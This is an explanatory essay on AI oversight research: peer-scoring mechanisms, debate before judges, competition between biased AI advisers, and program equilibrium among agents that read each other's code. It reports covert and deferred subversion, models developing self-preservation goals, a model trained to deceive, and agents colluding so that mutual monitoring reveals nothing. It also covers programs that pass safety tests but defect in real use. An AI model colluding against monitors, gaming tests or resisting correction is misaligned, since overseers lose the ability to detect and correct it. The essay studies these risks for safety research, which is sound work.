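The closer the types' beliefs are, the more the score must be scaled up to deter lying. If one type believes there is a 50% chance that the other agent has a high signal and another type believes the chance is 51%, the score must be multiplied by 5,000 to deter a lie worth 1 to the agent. The principal also has to know what each type believes.

Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports high and the other always reports low, neither can gain by changing its report, and the principal learns nothing. The agents could do better by colluding, which means cooperating in a way that defeats the principal's purpose. If both always report high, each gets 7/9, compared with an average of 2/3 when both are honest. Either could gain by breaking this agreement, but they would have a reason to make it if they could hold each other to it. Bergemann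 and colleagues leave designing rules that prevent collusion to later work.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried a related method on language models. They score a model's answer by how much it helps another model, the expert, to predict a third model's answer. No one needs to know the correct answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive. Retraining it with scores from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of its lost truthfulness. In their basic theorem, honesty is the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. They proved this for models that share a prior, and proved an approximate version for models with different priors, provided there are enough models and their priors come from the same population.

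Rewards can also depend on what other agents do. Suppose two agents both see the state and each choose an action. One wants to overshoot the state by some amount and the other wants to undershoot it by the same amount, but the principal doesn't know the amount or which agent is which. If she fines each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between their actions, agents who want to miss by 0.2 will miss by only 0.02. She can make the errors as small as she likes by raising the fine.

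The fine makes the agents agree, but they agree on the right action only because their biases cancel out. If the biases were 0.2 and 0.1, the same fine would push both agents towards overshooting by 0.15. Bergemann and colleagues designed more complicated rewards for opposite biases of unequal size, but these only work if the principal knows exactly how one agent's bias depends on the other's. They acknowledge that their method can't achieve the ideal outcome if the biases vary independently.

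### When the principal is also an AI system

In many systems, an AI agent splits a job among other agents and combines their answers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the supervising agent is like an employer. The other agents see material that it doesn't, and reading everything they read would defeat the purpose of delegating. If their goals differ from its goals, they may exploit what it can't see.

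Safety researchers call it covert subversion when a model secretly works against its principal now, and deferred subversion when it behaves well to gain trust that it can abuse later. Rauba and colleagues consider these terms unnecessary, because economists already know the problems as moral hazard and adverse selection. The match is helpful but not exact, because in economics a contract separates what an agent hides beforehand from what it does afterwards, and it isn't clear what the contract with an AI agent would be. Rauba and colleagues suggest that public release could play this role.

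They reply to two main objections. The first is that even people don't maximise utility, and they answer that developers explicitly train AI agents to optimise something. The second is that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They answer that checking will still take substantial resources, and that even a full view of a model's internal states might not reveal its intentions. Both replies are plausible, though the first again assumes that an agent comes to want what its training rewards.

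This matters for their own proposal. They argue that reinforcement learning rewards can't be the whole solution, since these rewards haven't stopped models from developing self-preservation goals. But mechanism design can only restrict what agents can do or reward them for what they do. If rewards don't reliably influence AI agents, the principal has to rely more on restrictions.

### What the principal must be able to do

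All these schemes require the principal to commit to her rules. Suppose more capable agents are more biased, and she promises every agent a cap of 0.78. A capable agent then loses nothing by revealing its ability. But once it does, she would do better to lower its cap to 0.7. An agent that expects her to break her promise will therefore pretend to be less capable than it is.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) studies agents whose reports and behaviour today affect their permissions tomorrow. The prospect of more freedom later can keep an agent honest and obedient now. In the paper's simplest example, the restrictions needed because of what the agent knew at the start shrink over time, but those needed because of its hidden actions may not, so its freedom may not grow steadily. The paper assumes that the principal commits to the whole plan at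 the beginning.

The peer scores and the fines for disagreement also require that the principal can give rewards of any size without giving anything up herself. A bonus for an employee comes out of the employer's profit, whereas a reward in training is just a number. If the principal knew that an agent's bias was 0.25, she could deduct 0.5 from its reward for each unit of action, and it would always choose the right action. But she would have to measure the action, and in practice training rewards need an upper limit.

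After an agent is trained, the principal can often only approve or refuse its actions. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models a principal who can score an agent's stated confidence against what happens and let the agent proceed if that confidence is high enough. An agent that values its autonomy then has a reason to misstate its confidence, and the principal can't offer the payments that economists normally use to make honesty worthwhile.

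The agent also has to care about what the designer offers. A reward has no effect on an agent that is indifferent to it. An enforceable cap still limits such an agent, but the designer can't learn about the agent by offering a looser cap if it doesn't want one.

A principal who cannot influence an agent's incentives can still decide what to delegate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating every kind of decision requires almost perfect alignment, but that delegating particular kinds can make sense with a moderately misaligned agent if its knowledge advantage over the principal is large enough.

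A designer can also limit what the agent sees. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who asks an AI system which patients need a risky treatment. The system wants either to help or to do as much harm as possible, and no reward can change its goal. Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, and she gives the system an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need the treatment, and the system reports this. In the worst case, the smaller group still contains exactly those patients, but the system reports that two thirds of the larger group need the treatment and nobody else does. Two thirds of 60% is the 40% she knows to be correct, so she believes the report and treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit.

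She can reduce the risk by revealing only attributes that pick out small groups. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the attribute separates 1% of them from the rest, a hostile system can cause her to treat at most 1% wrongly, but a helpful one can identify at most 1% who need it.

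## Can competition between misaligned agents protect the principal?

A principal who depends on one adviser of unknown alignment can limit what it sees or does. If she consults two advisers with different goals, each may also have a reason to expose what the other hides. Courts rely on this when they hear both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Researchers have studied this in debates, where a designer makes two AI systems rivals by rewarding only the winner, and in markets, where companies offer AI models that serve conflicting interests.

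### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue before a human judge. Both agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Each agent is rewarded only for winning, so the game is constant-sum. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

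Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob then says Bali, which the judge likes better. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge didn't need to think of the passport, because Alice had a reason to bring it up.

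The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They thought the claim needed testing, but they also proved how much debate could achieve if both agents played perfectly.

Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but can't count all the primes. Alice also has to state the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way, and after about 20 splits only one number is left for the judge to check.

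Debate lets a judge with limited time go beyond problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, and handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

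### Flaws that neither side can find

The PSPACE result assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power. If they don't, an honest agent can lose to what Beth Barnes called an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both agents can tell from a quick test that the claim is false. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and both agents may lack the computing power to do that.

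*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side can always win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters judge that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close to 75%. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it does grow if small errors in individual judgements can change the conclusion. However, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that people could check given enough time.

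*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false step to estimating the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice earns points by picking one of his estimates and correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she averages zero. Hiding the flaw from Bob therefore earns her nothing if she can't find it herself.

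This method also rejects some true arguments. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to its conclusion. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions and requires fitting Bob's strategy to hers.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method that works for the same problems and on every individual question. Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 studies support it, and Alice names 66 that she says do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she named only 50, a single false claim could change the conclusion, and Bob's chance might be only one in 50. The rules therefore let Bob object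 that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

The savings increase when each claim rests on further claims. If each rests on 99 others, there are 970,299 items at the bottom of three levels. If each level is as stable as in the example, one debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a lie, so about 300 debates catch it with 99% probability. Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both agents, meaning it is best whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through questions and answers.

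### Judges who can be misled

These guarantees allow for some random variation in people's answers, but not for judges who are consistently wrong about certain questions. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can mislead judges. They had 369 people each read an AI-written debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and none of the four types of trick had a statistically significant effect by itself.)

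The experiment may overstate the danger, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the tricks, and because they kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge. But agents trained to win would probably find better tricks.

People don't have time to judge every debate, so developers would also need AI judges, but the evidence that debate helps them is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a negative result for weaker AI models, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker judges on problems with checkable answers. Earlier experiments found that debate helped most when the agents could quote from a text the judge couldn't see.

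### One adviser with an interest in the outcome

An agent in a debate wants the judge to declare it the winner, but a company that offers an AI model may care more about what its users go on to do. Economists study this kind of influence with persuasion games, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits to a rule for what it will say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, draws the correct conclusions from what she hears and does what is best for her. The sender can influence her only by choosing how much to reveal.

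*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose 60% of patients need drug A and the rest need drug B, but only the models can tell which drug a patient needs. The doctor's payoff is 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each model gets the same payoff, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug.

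| | Doctor | Model A | Model B | Average of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs A, gets A** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Needs A, gets B** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Needs B, gets B** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Needs B, gets A** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the doctor can consult only model A, the model does best by revealing nothing. She then prescribes A to everyone and is right 60% of the time. If she can consult only model B, the model does best by recommending B for everyone who needs it and for two thirds of those who need A. Half of its recommendations of B are then correct, which is just enough for her to follow them. She is again right 60% of the time, so neither model makes her more accurate than she would be without advice.

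Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, worked out how much a lone misaligned adviser can help. In their model, the user has to answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and the adviser wants her to say yes as often as possible. They proved that the adviser can close at most half the gap between the score she expects on her own and a perfect score. She can expect to get at least half the answers right unaided, so the adviser can multiply her expected score by at most 1.5. In one example with six questions, the adviser multiplies it by 39/31, or about 1.26. If the answers are independent, she gains nothing.

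### Why two biased advisers can be enough

Suppose the doctor consults both models. If either one told her everything, she would always prescribe the right drug, whatever the other did. Model A would then get 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on average, and model B 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. In a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by switching to full disclosure, so they must be getting at least 2.2 and 1.8, and the average of their payoffs is at least 2. The table shows that this average is always 1 more than the doctor's payoff, so her payoff must be at least 1, which means she always prescribes the right drug.

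This argument works because the two biases cancel when averaged. More generally, Collina and colleagues require that some weighted mix of the models' payoffs comes close to the user's. If *u* is the user's payoff and *Uᵢ* is model *i*'s, there must be weights *wᵢ* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σ *wᵢUᵢ* + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every situation. In geometric terms, the user's payoff must lie in or near the convex hull of the models' payoffs, apart from the constant. In the doctor's case, the weights are 0.5 each, *c* is −1 and ε is 0. Nobody needs to know the weights. In equilibrium, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε.

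The condition fails if the models share a bias. If both had model A's payoffs, each would do best when the doctor prescribed A to everyone, so neither would reveal anything. She would be right 60% of the time, however many such models she consulted. The best weighted mix of their payoffs would approximate hers with an error of 0.5, even if the mix could include a model that is indifferent to everything, so she is guaranteed a payoff of only 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

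### What the user and the providers have to do

Collina and colleagues proved three versions of this result. All three assume that providers commit to how their models will respond and that the weighted-mix condition holds.

| What the user does | What else the theorem assumes | What she is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every model and chooses the best action | An aligned model could show her the best action | An aligned model's value, minus 2ε |
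| Reports her beliefs honestly and usually chooses the best action | What she knows and what the models know largely overlap | The best possible value, minus 2ε and further errors |
| Tests every model and uses only the best one | Nothing | An aligned model's value, minus 2ε |

The second theorem allows for users who make mistakes, but its bound is very loose. Even with only two actions and ε equal to 0, guaranteeing a loss below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes about 10<sup>22</sup> rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

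The third theorem's setting is closer to how an employer might choose an AI supplier. If the chosen model serves the user poorly, any other provider could win her over by offering what an aligned model would. In equilibrium no provider wants to do so, so she must already be doing well.

The first and third theorems require the user to know how each model will behave and to use it optimally. A provider commits to a model's behaviour, in a sense, when it releases the model with fixed weights, but users can't tell from the weights how it will behave. They could test it, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently afterwards. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about users are demanding, and note that assuming commitment will become less realistic if models change more as they are used.

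For competition to protect the doctor, providers also have to respond to each other. Suppose each drug company's model behaves as if it were her only adviser. Model A reveals nothing, so she learns only what model B tells her, and she is right 60% of the time even though the biases still cancel. Model A gets an average payoff of 1 and could get 2.2 by disclosing everything, but its provider has to notice this to make the change. Collina and colleagues prove the general point with an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer ignore each other. The judge gets a payoff of 5/3, while full information would give her 2.

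Providers might also pay each other not to compete. Suppose company A's bonus is 4 and company B's is 1. The condition still holds, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. But whenever a patient who needs B gets A, company A gains 3 and company B loses 2, so company A could pay company B to keep quiet and both would gain. The theorems don't cover such deals, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing its strategy alone.

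### Do the biases of real models cancel?

Developers may all aim for the user's payoff and miss it in different directions. Collina and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and average out to zero, a simple average of enough models will satisfy the condition. For example, their formula requires 530 models to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1 when there are 10 actions and 100 situations. If the models also share an error, perhaps because their developers used similar data and methods, adding more models won't remove it.

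To test the condition, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios in the role of an ordinary person. They treated these ratings as the user's payoffs and reworded the prompt to create 100 imperfect models. The best weighted mix of these models had an average squared error 52% lower than that of the best single model. When the researchers asked for film ratings and compared them with real viewers' ratings, the best mix lowered the error by as much as 75%.

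But the simple average of the film variants did worse than the best single variant. If their errors had been independent and centred on the viewers' ratings, averaging 100 variants would have cut the squared error to about a hundredth of a typical variant's. The variants seem to have shared much of their error, as one would expect from prompts for the same model. The theorems also depend on the largest error in any situation, and a mix can have a low average error but still be badly wrong in a few cases.

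A third test used nine language models and real people's answers to opinion polls. The best mix of models matched individual people's answers more closely than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

Finally, the researchers simulated the game in which the user picks one model. They used two invented sets of payoffs and one based on film ratings, where each model's payoffs reflected the tastes of one genre's fans. The models took turns changing what they offered, and a model the user hadn't picked could win her over only by offering her something better. Even in the worst equilibrium, she always got at least what the theorem guarantees, and usually more. In most cases, adding even a second model made a considerable difference. The models in the simulation knew everyone's payoffs and could calculate their best responses exactly, which is much harder in a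 real market.

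## When can self-interested agents cooperate with one another?

Competition between advisers protects a principal only while they can't hold each other to a deal. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can hold each other to a deal, without a shared goal or a court to enforce it, if they expect to meet again or if each can inspect how the other makes its decisions.

### Meeting again

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed last round. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is at least 1/2. If the players are perfectly patient but unsure whether they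 will meet again, δ is the probability that they will.

If the players know which round is last, then in theory they cannot deter defection by threatening to punish it. In a game of 100 rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect then. Since they will defect in round 100 anyway, a defection in round 99 brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher's colleagues nevertheless cooperated in many of their hundred rounds. According to the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*, economists have had most success explaining such behaviour by assuming that the players lack some information about each other.

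The general result for repeated games is the folk theorem. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) states it, patient players can reach any combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided that they could produce those payoffs by mixing the outcomes in the table and that each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 1.

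These conditions exclude very few outcomes. Both mutual cooperation and permanent defection meet them. So does an arrangement in which Row cooperates in every round while Column defects in six rounds out of ten. Row would average 1.2 per round and Column 4.2, and Row would accept this because any defection by Row would lead to permanent defection and a payoff of 1 per round. The folk theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but not whether they will or how they will divide the gains.

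### Learning to cooperate

Agents that learn by trial and error tend to end up defecting. A standard reinforcement learner treats the other player as part of a fixed environment, so it ignores how its own behaviour affects what the other learns. Early in training, the other player's moves hardly depend on earlier rounds, so defecting brings a higher reward and no punishment. Both learners therefore defect more and more.

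*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to correct this. An action's advantage is how much better its result is for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high advantage for the learner. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the sum of the learner's own recent advantages by the current action's advantage for the other player. This term favours actions that help the other player when things have been going well for the learner, and actions that hurt the other player when they have been going badly. The trained agents played much like tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

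Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models from several families greedy in three different games. With Advantage Alignment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 2.96 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without the method's extra term. The researchers also trained new agents to do as well as possible against fixed opponents. Against the Qwen model, the new agents learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning, they learned to cheat, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock.

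The method isn't fully reliable, since two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. It also needs both players' rewards during training, which rival developers may not want to share. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes part of its success to a strong initial bias towards cooperation. Influencing how another agent learns also doesn't always benefit that agent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studied exploitative uses of this influence as well as cooperative ones. For its cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it changed the influencing agent's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave that agent its highest payoff.

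### Reading each other's programs

Software agents can sometimes cooperate even if they meet only once, because they can show each other their code. Suppose each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose which programs to submit.

The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Researchers described this program in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. He also proved a folk theorem for such games, which shows that letting programs read each other allows nearly as wide a range of equilibrium outcomes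 as repeating the game does, including very unequal ones.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against one another. Two versions that differ only in a comment or the programming language would not cooperate. This limitation matters less for copies of a single AI model, which are identical.

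A more flexible program could simulate the other and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem with a program that cooperates straight away with a small probability and otherwise copies what the other program does against it. If that probability is 1%, the chain of simulations between two such programs ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects would get only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average against Oesterheld's program. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs relying on simulation can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows unless they share a source of random numbers.

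### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They called it FairBot, but later papers use the name DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit this program, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

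Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that, of about 100 computer science students and faculty asked, around 95% expected both programs to search without success and then defect.

Each program stops searching once it has tried every proof up to some maximum length, so it can't run forever. The outcome depends on whether a short enough proof exists. One can prove what a program does without running it, just as one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair.

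The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true", it can also prove *C*. A sound system can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove anyway, although one might expect a good system to prove it for every statement.

Let *C* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *C* is provable, each program can find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and *C* is true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this much without knowing whether *C* is true. By Löb's theorem, *C* is then provable. Critch and colleagues outline how the underlying argument works:

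1. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that refers to itself. It states: "If *L* is provable, then both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose *L* is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is such a proof, the programs find it and cooperate. So if *L* is provable, both programs cooperate.
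4. That is exactly what *L* states, so the steps so far amount to a proof of *L*.
5. Since *L* is provable, it follows from *L* that both programs cooperate.

These five steps form a finite proof, which both programs can find. The self-reference is contained in the single sentence *L*, so neither program has to reason endlessly about the other's reasoning about its own.

The argument doesn't show that two DupocBots will defect, because a proof of defection wouldn't cause a DupocBot to do anything. It would, however, cause a CupodBot (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection") to defect. By the same argument with the moves swapped, two CupodBots find a proof that they will both defect, and so they do, even though CupodBot seems friendlier because it gives the other player the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues suggest that this could apply to human institutions, in which case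 two institutions should adopt a policy before they open their inner workings to each other. The policy should be to cooperate once they know that the other will, rather than to cooperate until they know that it won't.

Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with idealised programs that could search for proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that the result also holds when the programs can only search for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. It also shows that the two programs can be written quite differently, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other will. The proof doesn't have to make the other's cooperation certain. Critch and colleagues describe programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate with at least 90% probability, and cooperate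 with 90% probability themselves if they find one. Two such programs both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

Trying every possible proof would take far too long in practice, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with proof length. But if the programs try the right proof first, they can finish in a fraction of a second.

DupocBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 3 when it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot exploits unconditional cooperators but cooperates with DupocBot and with copies of itself, at least if there is no limit on the length of its proofs.

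### Checking the outcomes by machine

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the proofs' validity doesn't depend on who wrote them, because Lean checks them all.

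The work showed that Critch and colleagues had been wrong about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". They had stated that this program would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone. Suppose there is a proof of the quoted statement. The program then defects, which makes "I cooperate" false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false first part is true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem this implies that the program does find a proof and defects.

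Duclaux and colleagues also showed that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in either program's code turns it into the other. Critch and colleagues had guessed the outcome but couldn't rely on this symmetry, because their proof system might treat the two moves differently. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the moves turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, it must be the one that defects.

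With the payoffs used so far, the two programs' results are as follows, with the row program's payoff first:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

A player choosing between these two programs does better by submitting DupocBot, whichever one the other player submits. Both players therefore cooperate, unlike in the original game.

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. In these cases, one program plays a certain move only because its search for a proof fails, and the other would have to prove, within the same length limit, that the search fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. The same problem leaves open whether a PrudentBot with a length limit cooperates with a copy of itself.

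### Seeing only part of the other agent

AI agents rarely have complete access to each other. An agent may be able to send test questions to another without seeing its code, or may know only that the same company made them both. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the other program's code.

They proved that cooperation collapses if both players can deviate undetectably, meaning that each player can replace any program it was going to submit with one that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move the player chooses. The equilibria in fixed programs then have exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria in fixed moves of the original game, which for the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. A replacement that looks the same doesn't change the other player's move, so a player whose move wasn't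 already a best response would switch to a program that made a better one.

Safety testing can fail when others see only how a program behaves on a set of tests, because its owner can submit a program that passes all of them and defects everywhere else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter this behaviour only if the program can't distinguish them from real use.

To study cases in between, they ran simulations with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Each program scored 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 3 and the cooperator scored −1. When programs could identify each other exactly, there were equilibria with full cooperation, with none, and with mutual cooperation 61% of the time. The researchers then simulated 1,000 populations that started with random shares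 of the eight programs, and programs that scored above average became more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one.

They then reduced transparency, which they measured as the share of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. The signals made programs harder to tell apart if they behaved similarly or, in a second set of simulations, if their code was similar. Each program cooperated if there was a high enough probability that it was facing a program it would cooperate with. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

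| Probability required before cooperating | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signals based on behaviour** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Signals based on code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With a required probability of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

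The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs, which are far simpler than a language model. They also depend on the assumption that the proofs needed in the unsolved pairings are too long to find. If those proofs can be found, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency. Reducing transparency slightly could then lead to more cooperation.

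### When cooperation is collusion

These results would be bad for the prosecutor in the original story, because the robbers cooperate by staying silent. The payoff table doesn't include the prosecutor, so the theory works the same way whether cooperation helps or harms everyone else.

Many proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on AI agents to check one another, which puts the principal in the prosecutor's position. Suppose she rewards each of two agents for reporting the other's misconduct. If each is tempted to report but both would rather that neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion. It raises the agents' welfare from 1 to 3, while the principal learns nothing.

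Repetition can undermine schemes that work well once. In the peer-scoring scheme that Bergemann and colleagues proposed, two agents averaged 2/3 each when both reported honestly and 7/9 each when they colluded by always reporting a high signal. An agent could get 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a low signal. Suppose the agents meet repeatedly, see each other's past reports, and return to honesty for good once either breaks the agreement. An agent that breaks it gains 2/9 once and loses 1/9 in every later round. The collusion therefore holds if the agents value each round at least two thirds as much as the one before it.

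The principal could respond by offering informers more. If a lone defector in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gets 11 instead of 5, the threat of permanent defection can keep the agents silent only if they value the next round at least 80% as much as the present one, up from 50%. But a larger reward doesn't help against two DupocBots. If one player instead submits a program that informs, the other player's DupocBot will inform too, so the first player never collects the reward for informing alone. Submitting DupocBot therefore remains a best response to DupocBot, however large that reward is.

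If agents could use what they know about each other to collude, a principal who wants to prevent this has to limit what they can find out. The proof by Duclaux and colleagues implies that in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, hiding one agent from the other is enough. If the hidden agent is a monitor, and the agent it monitors can't detect whether it deviates, then the monitor's equilibrium move must be a best response, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to report. The monitored agent then does best to report too. Agents that meet repeatedly can still collude, because each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds.

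Two agents in a debate have no reason to collude if they care only about winning, because the game is then constant-sum. If both also want to keep the judge from discovering something, the game is no longer constant-sum, and they may have a reason to collude.

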